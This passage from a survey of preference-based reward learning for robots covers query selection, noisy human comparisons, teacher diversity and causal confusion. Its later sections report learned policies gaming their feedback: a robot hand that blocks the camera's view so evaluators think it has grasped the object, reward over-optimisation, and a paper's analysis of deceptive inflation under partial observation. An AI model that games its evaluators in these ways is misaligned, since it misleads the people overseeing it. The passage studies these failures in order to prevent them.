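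maximise min(E[1 − P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂)], E[1 − P(τ₂ ≻ τ₁)])

The program constructs the two rollouts itself instead of choosing from recorded ones. In a driving simulation, it learned the desired utility faster than methods that didn't select their questions or didn't construct new rollouts. The researchers also tried the method with real people.

However, the rule can rate a useless question as highly as an informative one. In the example with two hypotheses, the pair for which they predict 90% and 10% removes half the volume whatever the answer, but so does the pair for which both predict a coin toss. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same rollout twice is an optimal question under volume removal. They argue that the method works in practice only because the search for the best pair usually gets stuck at a different solution.

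### Questions that people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, which takes about the same amount of computation and gives a pair of identical rollouts the lowest possible score. In simulations with 100 artificial teachers, information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks. The teachers also made far fewer mistakes with information gain than with volume removal, though only slightly fewer than with random questions.

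The researchers then tested both rules with 15 people in simulations of driving and of tossing an object into a basket, and with 12 people in experiments with a Fetch robot, which has a single arm on a wheeled base. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. In all three settings, participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier. Volume removal also produced more pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and this difference was significant in the two simulations.

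At the end of the simulations, participants compared the best behaviour under each of the two learned utilities and significantly preferred the one from information gain. This is stronger evidence than a match with artificial weights, because people judged the resulting behaviour. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, an overview of his group's work, Bıyık describes information gain as ten times as data-efficient as methods such as volume removal. His group has since used a version of information gain to learn which gaits users of a lower-body exoskeleton prefer.

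The program can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. It subtracts a penalty from the gain of each question, for instance to account for the teacher's time. If the penalty is always 0.1 bits, the program stops once no pair of rollouts would yield more than that. It has no reason to continue in the hope of a better question, because earlier answers never make later questions more informative on average.

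A program that chooses one question at a time, without planning ahead, loses relatively little information. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it gets at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence of questions if it asks about three times as many. The proof ignores sampling errors and assumes a finite list of possible questions. Both the proof and the method depend on an accurate model of how people choose.

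### Asking in batches

Finding the best question can keep the teacher waiting. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) reports that volume removal took between 79 and 189 seconds per question in five simulated tasks. Choosing ten questions at once reduced this to about 4 to 6 seconds per question.

The ten highest-scoring questions would make a poor batch because many of them would be nearly the same. The researchers' best method, *successive elimination*, works like this:

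1. The program generates 500,000 random pairs of rollouts and keeps the 200 that score highest.
2. It finds the two most similar questions among them, based on how the rollouts in each pair differ in features such as speed.
3. It drops the less informative of the two.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until ten questions are left.

The drawback of batches is that later questions can't use the earlier answers. In the worst case, batches of ten need ten times as many questions for the same guarantee, because the proof counts only one question per batch as useful. In an artificial task designed for a fair comparison, successive elimination needed more answers than choosing questions one by one, but fewer than choosing them at random. In two other tasks, batches did better than single questions, probably because the search for each single question got stuck. The time savings are partly due to the prepared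 list of pairs, which the one-by-one method didn't use.

Ten people answered 150 questions in simulations of driving and ball tossing. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving, and about 100 for reasonable tossing. Most participants had similar driving preferences, but they disagreed about which basket to aim for. The study shows that people can use the batches, but it tested no other method for comparison, so it doesn't show that batches save effort.

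*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik and Anari, 2024) later introduced a method based on *determinantal point processes*, probability models that favour varied sets. The method selects questions that are both informative and different from each other.

### Showing better behaviour over time

Choosing rollouts by information gain can make a successful learner look like it is failing. The program learns most from rollouts that its current estimate scores equally, because the teacher's ranking then breaks the tie, but those rollouts don't have to be good. A program that has already learned that a teacher likes dry, fast runs might still show a fast run with a spill next to a slow, dry one, and the teacher would see no progress.

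Dennler and colleagues show that the problem gets worse as the estimate improves. In their model, utility is a weighted sum of features that can be positive or negative. Once the estimated weights are nearly right, two rollouts that have the same estimated utility but differ as much as possible will both have true utilities close to zero.

An alternative is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a search method that needs only rankings. It samples candidates from a bell-shaped cloud, moves the centre of the cloud towards the winners and adjusts its shape. The candidates improve from round to round, but many are so similar that people struggle to rank them. Dennler and colleagues' method, *CMA-ES-IG*, spreads them out:

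1. The program draws many candidates from the cloud.
2. It divides them into as many clusters as the teacher will see behaviours, and shows the centre of each cluster.
3. The teacher ranks these behaviours.
4. The program updates both the cloud and a Plackett–Luce estimate of the teacher's utility weights.

The "IG" stands for information gain, but the program uses the distance between the clusters instead of calculating it. With 32 features, this substitute reduced the time to choose a question from 6.3 seconds to 5 milliseconds.

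The researchers first simulated 100 users, who each ranked four behaviours 30 times. They measured accuracy as the average agreement between estimated and true weights over the session, where 1 is perfect. With four features, information gain was more accurate, at 0.93 against 0.88 for CMA-ES-IG. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG was more accurate, at 0.52 against 0.37. CMA-ES-IG showed better behaviours on average than the other two methods at every number of features. It also did so in simulations of landing a spacecraft, driving, and designing a robot's face and voice. In those four tasks, which had four features each, its estimates were slightly less accurate than those from information gain.

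The 14 people who taught a robot arm and a small social robot tried all three methods. They rated how much the robot seemed to adapt to them on a scale from 0 to 8, giving CMA-ES-IG 5.2, CMA-ES 4.7 and information gain 4.5. CMA-ES-IG was significantly easier to use than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain. Participants also ranked CMA-ES-IG as their favourite overall.

These results describe how participants experienced teaching the robot. The researchers didn't know participants' true utilities, so the study doesn't show whose robot learned the most accurate preferences. The behaviours also came from ready-made collections of 1,000 handovers and 1,500 gestures, not from a policy that was still learning. But a teacher who sees progress may be willing to answer more questions, and a formula that counts only bits of information doesn't account for this.

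### Imagined rollouts in imagined places

The environment also limits what a question can teach. If a delivery robot's route never crosses grass, no comparison of its rollouts will show how much the teacher minds grass. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, let the program change the environment as well as the rollouts:

1. The program draws many possible sets of utility weights from its current distribution and keeps a few that differ widely.
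2. For each set, it works out the best rollout for a teacher with exactly those weights.
3. It calculates the information gain for every pair of these rollouts.
4. It changes the environment, for example by turning a paved road into grass, and repeats steps 2 and 3. A search method called Bayesian optimisation uses the earlier results to choose which environments to try.
5. The teacher sees the most informative pair from all the environments.

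In what the researchers call *counterfactual reasoning*, the person compares rollouts that are each ideal for a different kind of teacher. In simulations, the final correlation between estimated and true utilities was 0.998 for a lunar lander, 0.979 for a robot arm at a table and 0.906 for a delivery robot. Removing either the counterfactual rollouts or the environment search made learning slower or the result less accurate.

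In the user study, 25 people answered six queries per task. They saw the rollouts as arrows drawn over a picture of the scene. One baseline chose informative pairs from random rollouts in randomly varied environments. The other showed rollouts from a policy trained on the current average estimate, with some random actions, in a fixed environment. The table gives the median results:

| | CRED | Random rollouts | Current policy |
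|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with target utility, robot arm | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with target utility, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of comparison (1 to 7, higher is easier) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

All the differences between CRED and the baselines were significant except its lead over random rollouts in accuracy on the arm task. These are good results for six answers, but the researchers told participants to prefer keeping the arm away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. They then compared the estimates with weights they had chosen to represent these instructions. The study therefore shows how quickly CRED recovers a simple, clearly stated preference. People's own preferences may be vaguer and may not fit a weighted sum.

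### Looking for the best policy

A learner needs to know enough about utilities to choose the best policy, but not the utility of every possible rollout. If it already knows that dropping the cup is terrible, it gains nothing by finding out whether the teacher prefers a drop at step 50 or at step 80. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* presents an algorithm, PSPL (posterior sampling for preference learning), that chooses comparisons to help identify the best policy. PSPL draws two hypotheses from its posterior, each consisting of utility weights and a model of how actions lead to new states. It computes the best policy for each hypothesis and runs both policies for one episode, and a rater compares the two rollouts. As the plausible hypotheses become more alike, so do the policies, and the comparisons concentrate on behaviour that might be optimal.

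The paper proves a bound on *simple regret*, the difference in expected utility between the best policy and the one the algorithm finally chooses. With S states, A actions, H steps and K comparisons, the bound is roughly

√(S²AH³/K)

with high probability, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves it. An earlier set of comparisons from a competent rater multiplies it by a factor that shrinks exponentially as that set grows.

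Without such earlier data, the guarantee is weak at realistic scales. For a grid with 25 states, five actions and 20 steps, S²AH³ is 25 million, so guaranteeing a policy within one point of the best, out of a maximum of 20, would take on the order of 25 million comparisons. Actual learning may be much faster. The proof covers a version that uses exact posteriors, while the practical version approximates them by randomly dropping some of the data each time it draws a hypothesis. In two small control problems with simulated raters, the practical version had lower regret than two previous algorithms, one of which didn't use the earlier comparisons.

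### Informative questions or typical ones?

The most informative rollouts may be unlike anything the learner does. CRED generates rollouts that would be best for hypothetical teachers in hypothetical environments, and volume removal also constructs rollouts instead of taking them from the learner. When rollouts come from the current policy, the teacher compares the behaviour that the reward model has to score. In the Pong experiment by Christiano and colleagues, a reward model trained without comparisons of the learner's later behaviour rewarded endless volleys.

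In the CRED study, questions from the current policy did worst, which seems to favour imagined rollouts. But Tung and colleagues measured accuracy across the whole range of possible features, which favours questions that cover that range. They also assumed that utility is a weighted sum of the features. If so, an answer about extreme rollouts applies equally to ordinary ones, so asking about unusual rollouts has no disadvantage.

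If utility is not a weighted sum, the penalty that a program fits for spilling depends on which rollouts the person compares. Suppose a teacher considers a spill of x millilitres as bad as x² extra seconds of carrying time, so a ten-millilitre spill is as bad as 100 extra seconds. A program that fits a weighted sum to comparisons between dry runs and ten-millilitre spills will set the penalty at 10 seconds per millilitre. But if the learner never spills more than one millilitre, its worst spill is only as bad as one extra second, and the program will make the arm carry the cup far too slowly. Comparisons of the learner's own runs would give a penalty close to one second per millilitre. That would be right for the current policy but far too low if a later policy began to spill more.

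The choice of pairs also affects what the teacher's answers can measure. A utility function can be fitted to deliberately chosen pairs because the fit accounts for which rollouts the teacher saw. But a win rate is an average over random rollouts of each policy, so choosing pairs deliberately can bias it. If the program shows only close contests, for example, the share of wins will move towards one half even if one policy is usually much better.

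Several of these methods are compromises. *APRIL* compares each new attempt with the best one so far, PSPL compares policies that could each be optimal, and CMA-ES-IG spreads its candidates around the best region it has found. A program could also ask broad questions early, while it knows little about the teacher, and later reserve a share of the questions for random rollouts from the current policy. On a real robot, safety also limits the choice. Spilling a full cup may be the quickest way to learn how much a teacher minds spills, but Bıyık and Sadigh warn that where safety is critical, the robot must not try unsafe actions in its search for good questions.

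## When do rankings mislead the learner?

Even a well-chosen pair of rollouts can mislead the learner. The teacher may pick the wrong rollout, or the learner may infer the wrong reason for a correct choice.

### How reliable are people's comparisons?

Two people who compare the same pair typically disagree around 25% of the time, according to *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which cites earlier work on language models. If both judge by the same standard and each errs independently with probability e, they disagree when exactly one of them errs, with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 25% then corresponds to an error rate of about 15% per person. Some of the disagreement may reflect different tastes, in which case neither person is wrong.

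Christiano and colleagues suggest that human answers were often less useful than scripted ones in their Atari experiments because people made mistakes and different contractors judged the same training run inconsistently. The contractors also worked at an uneven pace, so many of their answers may have covered only a narrow range of situations in the game.

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, simulates such weaknesses with scripted teachers. One sometimes gives the wrong answer, another skips pairs in which both clips are poor, and a third gives more weight to the end of a clip. A bias towards the end matters more for whole episodes than for short clips. If each step counts 1% less than the one after it, the first step of a 200-step cup run has only 14% of the weight of the last, so an early spill counts against the rollout much less than a late one.

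In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested several of these weaknesses on simulated robots. One scripted teacher followed the Bradley–Terry model and chose the worse rollout in fewer than 3% of comparisons, but the resulting policy did much worse than one trained with an error-free teacher. Adding more comparisons with the same share of mistakes seemed to make the policy worse. Policies were also much worse when the teacher skipped pairs of poor rollouts, even though skipping adds no wrong answers. The reward model probably had too little information about which of two failures was worse.

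The simplest remedy is to allow for a 10% chance that an answer is random, as Christiano and colleagues did. *B-Pref* tested this on a simulated walking robot, using 500 answers from a teacher that made mistakes, and found only marginal gains. The allowance applies equally to all answers, so it does not help identify the wrong ones.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* describes a method that learns a single representation of all the preferred clips and rewards each step of a new rollout for being similar to it. Because the method doesn't fit each comparison separately, one wrong answer has less influence. Its performance stayed stable as the error rate rose from 0 to 20%, while some competing methods lost up to 73% of theirs on certain datasets. But when errors were rare, some of those methods did better on individual datasets.

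### Do scripted teachers give realistic results?

Most experiments use scripted teachers, so their results may not carry over to people. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared scripted and human teachers directly. The paper's method, VOTP, starts with ten labelled pairs of clips. It uses a pretrained video model to measure how similar these clips are to thousands of unlabelled ones, then uses the similarities to guess which clip in each unlabelled pair a teacher would prefer. Finally, it fits a reward model to both the real and guessed preferences.

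The table shows normalised scores for the walking and hopping tasks and success rates in per cent for the others, averaged over five training runs:

| Task | Scripted teacher | Human teacher |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Two-legged walker, with data from a partly trained policy | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Two-legged walker, with some expert data | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 |
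| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The average fell by only about three points, mostly because of the walker with expert data. That is also the only task where the difference clearly exceeds the variation between training runs. Without it, the averages are 73.7 and 72.9. The scripted results were therefore a good guide to six of the seven tasks, but the exception could not have been identified from those results alone.

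Ten answers are a limited test of human reliability because ten comparisons are too few to tire anyone. But VOTP spreads each answer over many unlabelled pairs, so a single mistake can have a large effect. The human answers for the four manipulation tasks came from four people who did not work in robotics, and those for the other tasks from an existing dataset.

Human answers sometimes work better than scripted ones. For another hopping dataset, Luu and colleagues used human answers in their main experiments because scripted ones didn't work for any of the methods, even in large numbers. A script that adds up the simulator's rewards may miss something that people notice, such as whether a robot is about to fall.

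### Do people rank by summed reward?

Most of these scripts, and most reward models, assume that people prefer the rollout with the larger sum of step rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how far each decision fell short of the best one available. They call the total shortfall *regret*:

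regret(τ) = Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V\*(s) is the highest expected total reward from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the highest expected total reward if the learner first takes action a. The best action has zero regret. The probability of a preference follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with −regret(τ) in place of U(τ).

Suppose a robot is five squares from its goal and every step costs one point. In one clip it moves two squares towards the goal, and in another it moves two squares away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a teacher who adds up rewards has no preference. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to return. A teacher who judges by regret prefers the first clip with probability 0.98.

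Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better, using participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In the grid world they used, a delivery agent earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for running into a sheep. Road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the score by a point or two per move. Regret predicted the participants' preferences better than summed reward did, and reward functions fitted with the regret model generally led to better policies.

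This evidence comes from real people, but in a simple game whose rules the researchers had taught them. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface. Judging by regret also requires the teacher to recognise the best decision, which is harder for someone with little experience of the task.

The choice between the models often makes no difference for whole episodes. If two rollouts begin in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no chance, their difference in regret equals their difference in total reward. The models can disagree if the starting states differ. Suppose one cup run earns 5 of a possible 6 points, and another, which starts further from the table, earns 3 of a possible 3. The first run has the higher total reward but also the higher regret, because it fell 1 point short of its maximum.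 Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by showing rollouts that start in the same state.

The models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a risky shortcut gains 11 points half the time and otherwise loses 10, while the safe route always scores 0. An error-free teacher who judges outcomes ranks a lucky shortcut first, the safe route second and an unlucky shortcut last. The ranking would be the same if the gain were only 9 points, even though the shortcut would then lose points on average. A teacher who judges by regret ranks the shortcut, lucky or unlucky, above the safe route if the gain is 11 and below it if the gain is 9. Knox and colleagues proved more generally that unlimited comparisons based on regret always contain enough information to find the best policies. Comparisons based on summed reward don't always contain enough.

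Comparing clips of equal length can also mislead a learner that sums reward over steps. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change any preference between such clips, but it can change the best policy. If each step earns a point instead of costing one, the best policy is to avoid the goal and keep walking. Comparing whole episodes of different lengths helps because the constant adds more to the longer episode and no longer cancels out.

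A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), considers what happens when people judge by regret but the program assumes that they add up rewards. The fitted step scores are then estimates of each action's advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. If the estimates are exact, the mistake is harmless, because a learner that maximises the total still chooses the best actions. But if every score is slightly too high, the learner can collect points by never finishing. It can avoid this by picking the action with the highest score in each state, since a constant error doesn't affect that choice. The contrastive method of Hejna and colleagues assumes that people judge by regret and trains the policy directly.

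### When teachers want different things

If teachers have different tastes, their combined rankings may not describe anyone's preferences. Suppose 60 of 100 teachers want the cup to arrive quickly and 40 want a slow, steady run. The Bradley–Terry model gives the fast run a utility ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher than the slow one, as if a single teacher had a slight preference for it. A learner that maximises this utility goes fast every time, so 40 teachers always get the behaviour they like less. Collecting more answers only makes the learner more certain of the 0.41.

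Training a separate policy for each person solves this but needs many answers from everyone. Someone also has to check every policy before use. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of medical exoskeletons, for which US rules require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Their method, PREC (preference-based reward clustering), divides people into a small number of groups and trains one policy per group:

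1. A neural network learns a shared description of behaviour from everyone's rollouts by predicting how each action changes the state. It doesn't use the teachers' answers, so their mistakes can't affect it.
2. The program creates a reward model for each group.
3. It assigns each teacher to the group whose reward model best explains that teacher's answers.
4. It retrains each reward model on its own group's answers. Answers from everyone else count for 5% as much, which keeps very small groups stable.
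5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 eight times, then trains a policy for each group.

A few answers can be enough to infer which group a teacher belongs to. Suppose one group's reward model assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of a teacher's five answers, while another group's assigns 0.5 to each. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, there is a 91% probability that the teacher belongs to the first.

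Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 scripted users on four simulated walking and running robots. The users gave different weights to three qualities, such as energy use, posture and a regular gait, and each labelled 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad. With three or five groups and error-free labels, PREC gave users higher average satisfaction than one shared policy, separate policies or three other methods. It also did better for the least satisfied 30% of users. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

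The best approach depended on how many labels each user gave. On the hopping robot, PREC did much better overall than either a shared policy or separate policies when each user gave 10 to 50 labels. With 500 labels per user, separate policies gave the highest average satisfaction. The shared policy was among the best for the least satisfied users when labels were few, but its results for them dropped sharply between 100 and 500 labels per user, as conflicting answers accumulated.

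The users were simulated, and they gave absolute labels instead of rankings. The grouping step needs only the probability of each answer, so the method could in principle handle comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. But real people may not fall into a few groups, and their tastes may change as they use the robot.

### When the reward model picks the wrong feature

A reward model can mislead the learner even if all the teacher's answers are correct. When two features always occur together in the comparisons, the model may reward the one that merely accompanies good behaviour, an error that researchers call *causal confusion*.

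Tien and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated robots that reached for a target, fed a person with a spoon or scratched an itch on a person's arm. A script supplied 52,326 error-free comparisons of rollouts for each task. The researchers trained one policy on the fitted reward and another on the simulator's true reward, then scored both policies with the fitted reward:

| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
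|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Fitted score of the policy trained on the fitted reward | 45.0 | 277 | 16.6 |
| Fitted score of the policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124 | 10.3 |
| Success rate of the policy trained on the fitted reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate of the policy trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

The fitted rewards predicted almost all the new preferences correctly, but still gave much higher scores to the worse policies. The policies therefore failed because they had maximised the wrong objective, not because they lacked training.

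In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, instead of reducing its distance from the mouth. The two rules rank spoon positions in front of the face in the same order:

| Position of the spoon | Score for a short distance | Score for moving forward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
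| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm past the mouth | −10 | +10 |

Training on the wrong rule therefore helps at first, because it brings the spoon closer to the mouth. Further training moves the spoon past the mouth, and the true utility falls while the fitted score keeps rising, which is called *over-optimisation*. In the experiment, the robot learned to bring the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

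High accuracy on new comparisons didn't prevent this, because those comparisons showed the same kinds of rollouts as the training data. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%. A more useful test includes rollouts from the trained policy. The reaching robot, for example, ended up folding its arm and spinning. A person who compared that with a successful reach would see at once that the reward model had ranked them in the wrong order.

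Tien and colleagues looked for ways to prevent the problem. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the reward model had only learned to use it incorrectly. For scratching, more data and a larger reward model weren't enough. Performance rose sharply when they added an input that indicated whether the robot had scratched correctly, but someone has to know that the input is needed and how to calculate it.

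They also tried penalising behaviour that differed from the rollouts in the comparisons, but this made the results worse because the learner exploited the penalty too. The test doesn't rule out a penalty for leaving a policy that already works, as in FDPP, since these comparisons included many rollouts with random actions.

Another experiment added comparisons of the learner's latest rollouts in each of 50 rounds, but the policies still performed poorly. In the Pong experiment by Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, comparisons throughout training prevented bizarre behaviour. New comparisons can expose a wrong feature, but refitting the reward model to them doesn't always correct it. A teacher can use the comparisons to choose between saved versions of the policy and keep one from before its behaviour got worse.

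### Can reasons help?

A teacher who explains a choice can point directly to the right feature. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube in each task was always the same colour, so a reward model could get every comparison right from colour alone. The researchers then swapped the colours.

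Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each rollout as a list of numbers, φ. A pretrained language model converts the task description and the teacher's reason into lists of the same length, θ and ψ. The reward is the product φ·θ. The program splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) × ψ, and φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Training requires the reward from φ_reason to explain the teacher's choice. In the stricter version of the method, the reward from φ_rest must also be nearly equal for both rollouts. φ_rest can still describe other aspects of the task, such as whether the robot should pick up the cube or push it, but it can't explain why the teacher preferred one rollout.

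The program learns which numbers in φ describe size by training on several tasks, because the word "larger" doesn't identify them by itself. The larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when it had to put it somewhere, so only size was consistent with the same reason in both tasks.

With two training tasks, reasons raised accuracy for picking up cubes of swapped colours from 60% to 82%. When the reward model worked from camera images, accuracy rose from 17% to 71%, and with four tasks from 53% to 96%. Simply training the network to also predict the reason-related score was much less effective in the two-task tests. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, so teachers may not have to explain every choice.

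These experiments used correct reasons, which a script supplied along with the preferences. In the cube tasks, the reason was always that the cube was larger. A real teacher may give a vague reason or mention only one of several.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected reasons from people. For 350 pairs of clips of a simulated off-road robot, annotators chose the better clip and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The researchers compared this with *regularisation*, a penalty on large rewards and on sudden changes in reward between steps, which requires no reasons. They added the fitted reward to the simulator's own reward for the task, and three annotators later compared the resulting behaviour without knowing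 which policy had produced it. These are the results for the larger of two weights on the fitted reward:

| How the reward model was trained | Success rate | Preferred in blind comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and regularisation | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Annotators liked the behaviour much more when reasons were added to preferences, but they liked it even more with regularisation and no reasons. With the smaller weight, regularisation alone and all three together were about equally popular, at 68.3% and 67.2%. Reasons may have helped here mainly by making the reward model less erratic, which a simple penalty can also do.

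The two studies are compatible if reasons help most when the comparisons leave two explanations open. A smoothness penalty can't show whether a teacher cares about size or colour. Comparisons on separately named qualities, as in Freeform Preference Learning, also help identify what the teacher cares about. Researchers who know which features occur together can vary them separately, for instance by showing a large blue cube next to a small red one.

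### When bad behaviour looks good

Teachers can only rank what they see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the hand moved in front of the object as seen from the camera. On video this looked like a grasp, so the human evaluators rewarded it. The learner repeated whatever won comparisons, so it didn't need to intend any deception.

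The cup-carrying arm could do the same. Suppose a careful policy never spills and always has a utility of 1.5. A faster one has a utility of 2 when the cup stays full and −1 when it spills, which happens in 30% of runs, so its average utility is 1.1. If the water always lands where the camera can't see it, every fast run appears to have a utility of 2, and a teacher who trusts the video will prefer the fast policy. More answers based on the same video won't correct the mistake.

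A suspicious teacher can cause the opposite problem. If the teacher assumes that some spills are hidden, even a dry run may get a low rank. The arm can then improve its rank by stopping to show the dry floor to the camera, although this wastes time. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses teachers who see only part of an episode. It uses *deceptive inflation* for behaviour that makes a teacher overestimate the learner's performance, and *overjustification* for behaviour that sacrifices real performance to correct an underestimate. It proves that, under its assumptions, a learner that ends up with a suboptimal policy must show at least one of the two.

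The reward model can also lack information that the teacher uses. In one of Tien and colleagues' feeding tests, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had information about the food, and 4% of the time when it did not. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so only the reward model needed it, because the teacher's preferences depended on it.

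Supplying the missing information fixes both problems. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, which solved the problem with the hand. A second camera would show the spilled water, and a weight sensor under the cup would give the reward model the same information. Because episodic feedback comes after the episode, the teacher can also look at the floor or measure the water left in the cup before ranking the runs.

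## When are rankings better than demonstrations, corrections or automatic scores?

A teacher with an hour to train the cup-carrying arm could rank finished runs, demonstrate the task, take over when the arm makes a mistake, mark each run as a success or a failure, or let a program judge the runs. The table compares these options for 20-second runs, assuming that each judgment takes five seconds and leaving out the time needed to reset the scene.

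| Feedback | What the person must be able to do | Number per hour | What each one gives the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Carry the cup well by remote control | 180 | 200 good actions, in states the teacher reached |
| Correction | Notice a mistake as it happens and show a better continuation | 36 to 180 | Better actions, in states the learner reached |
| Comparison of two finished runs | Tell which run is better | 80 | At most one bit |
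| Success label | Tell whether a run meets a fixed standard | 144 | At most one bit |
| Automatic score | Describe the task, or demonstrate it a few times | No fixed limit | A score that may contain the same error every time |

The range for corrections assumes that a mistake happens halfway through a run and takes ten seconds to correct. If the arm makes a mistake in every run, the teacher can correct it 180 times an hour. If it makes a mistake in one run out of five, the teacher spends most of the hour watching successful runs and makes only 36 corrections.

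Comparing clips takes much less skill than giving a demonstration, and it provides feedback on what the learner actually does. But Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, estimate that a person comparing clips conveys only a few hundred bits per hour. Comparisons and demonstrations therefore work well together.

### Starting with demonstrations

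Ibarz and his co-authors tested a combination of demonstrations and comparisons on nine Atari games. An expert game tester recorded between 12 and 84 minutes of play per game, and the learner first imitated these recordings. It then practised using a reward model fitted to comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most runs, a script made the comparisons based on the game's true score. With only about 1,100 comparisons, the learner did better than imitation alone on seven of the nine games.

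At the researchers' rate of 750 comparisons an hour, a person would need an extra hour and a half to supply these answers, so imitation alone took less human time. But more demonstrations might not have closed the gap in scores. When the researchers left out half of the recordings, the combined method scored about the same.

Adding demonstrations to the comparisons also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Comparisons alone led to no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are so rare that an untrained learner almost never scores and most pairs of its clips look equally bad. In the games that benefited from demonstrations, a fifth of the recordings, often a single episode, was enough for a clear improvement. In Enduro, however, the expert played rather poorly, and the demonstrations held the learner back.

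Private Eye was the only game where comparisons made the imitated policy much worse. The program could prevent this by adding automatic comparisons that ranked clips of the expert above clips of the learner's early play.

Contractors' answers led to worse results than scripted ones in several games, and to better results only in Beamrider. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the learner became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they rewarded the learner for hitting the ball, so it sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. Comparing whole games might have avoided this, since the contractors would have seen what happened next.

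Demonstrations can also narrow the search for a teacher's utility weights before any comparisons begin. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) did this with DemPref, which they introduced in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. The program starts with a prior over the weights w and updates it after a demonstration τ_D:

P(w | τ_D) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(τ_D))

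Here β is the teacher's assumed competence. If the teacher demonstrates a slow run without spills, weights that penalise spills become more probable. The program then selects comparisons to determine details such as how much slowness the teacher would accept.

As a rough calculation, suppose a demonstration narrows each of ten independent weights to a fifth of its former range. It then supplies 10 × log₂ 5, or about 23 bits, and matching that would take at least 23 comparisons, even if every answer were correct. In simulations, DemPref needed fewer comparisons than a method that selected its questions without demonstrations. In a user study, participants felt that the robot learned what they wanted better with DemPref than with inverse reinforcement learning, which used demonstrations alone.

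### Going beyond the demonstrator

In Pong, the expert lost by an average of eight points, while the learner trained on the expert's recordings and scripted comparisons won by 19. But in Montezuma's Revenge, the learner scored only about 3,000 points, compared with the expert's 33,000 or so.

Rankings can help a learner outperform its demonstrator, even if nobody judges the learner's own attempts. Suppose a teacher carries the cup three times and spills 30, 20 and 10 millilitres of water. A policy cloned from these runs will spill about 20 millilitres on average. If the teacher also ranks the runs, a program can fit a utility function that penalises spilled water. This function scores a run with no spills above all three demonstrations, and reinforcement learning can use it to search for a policy that spills nothing.

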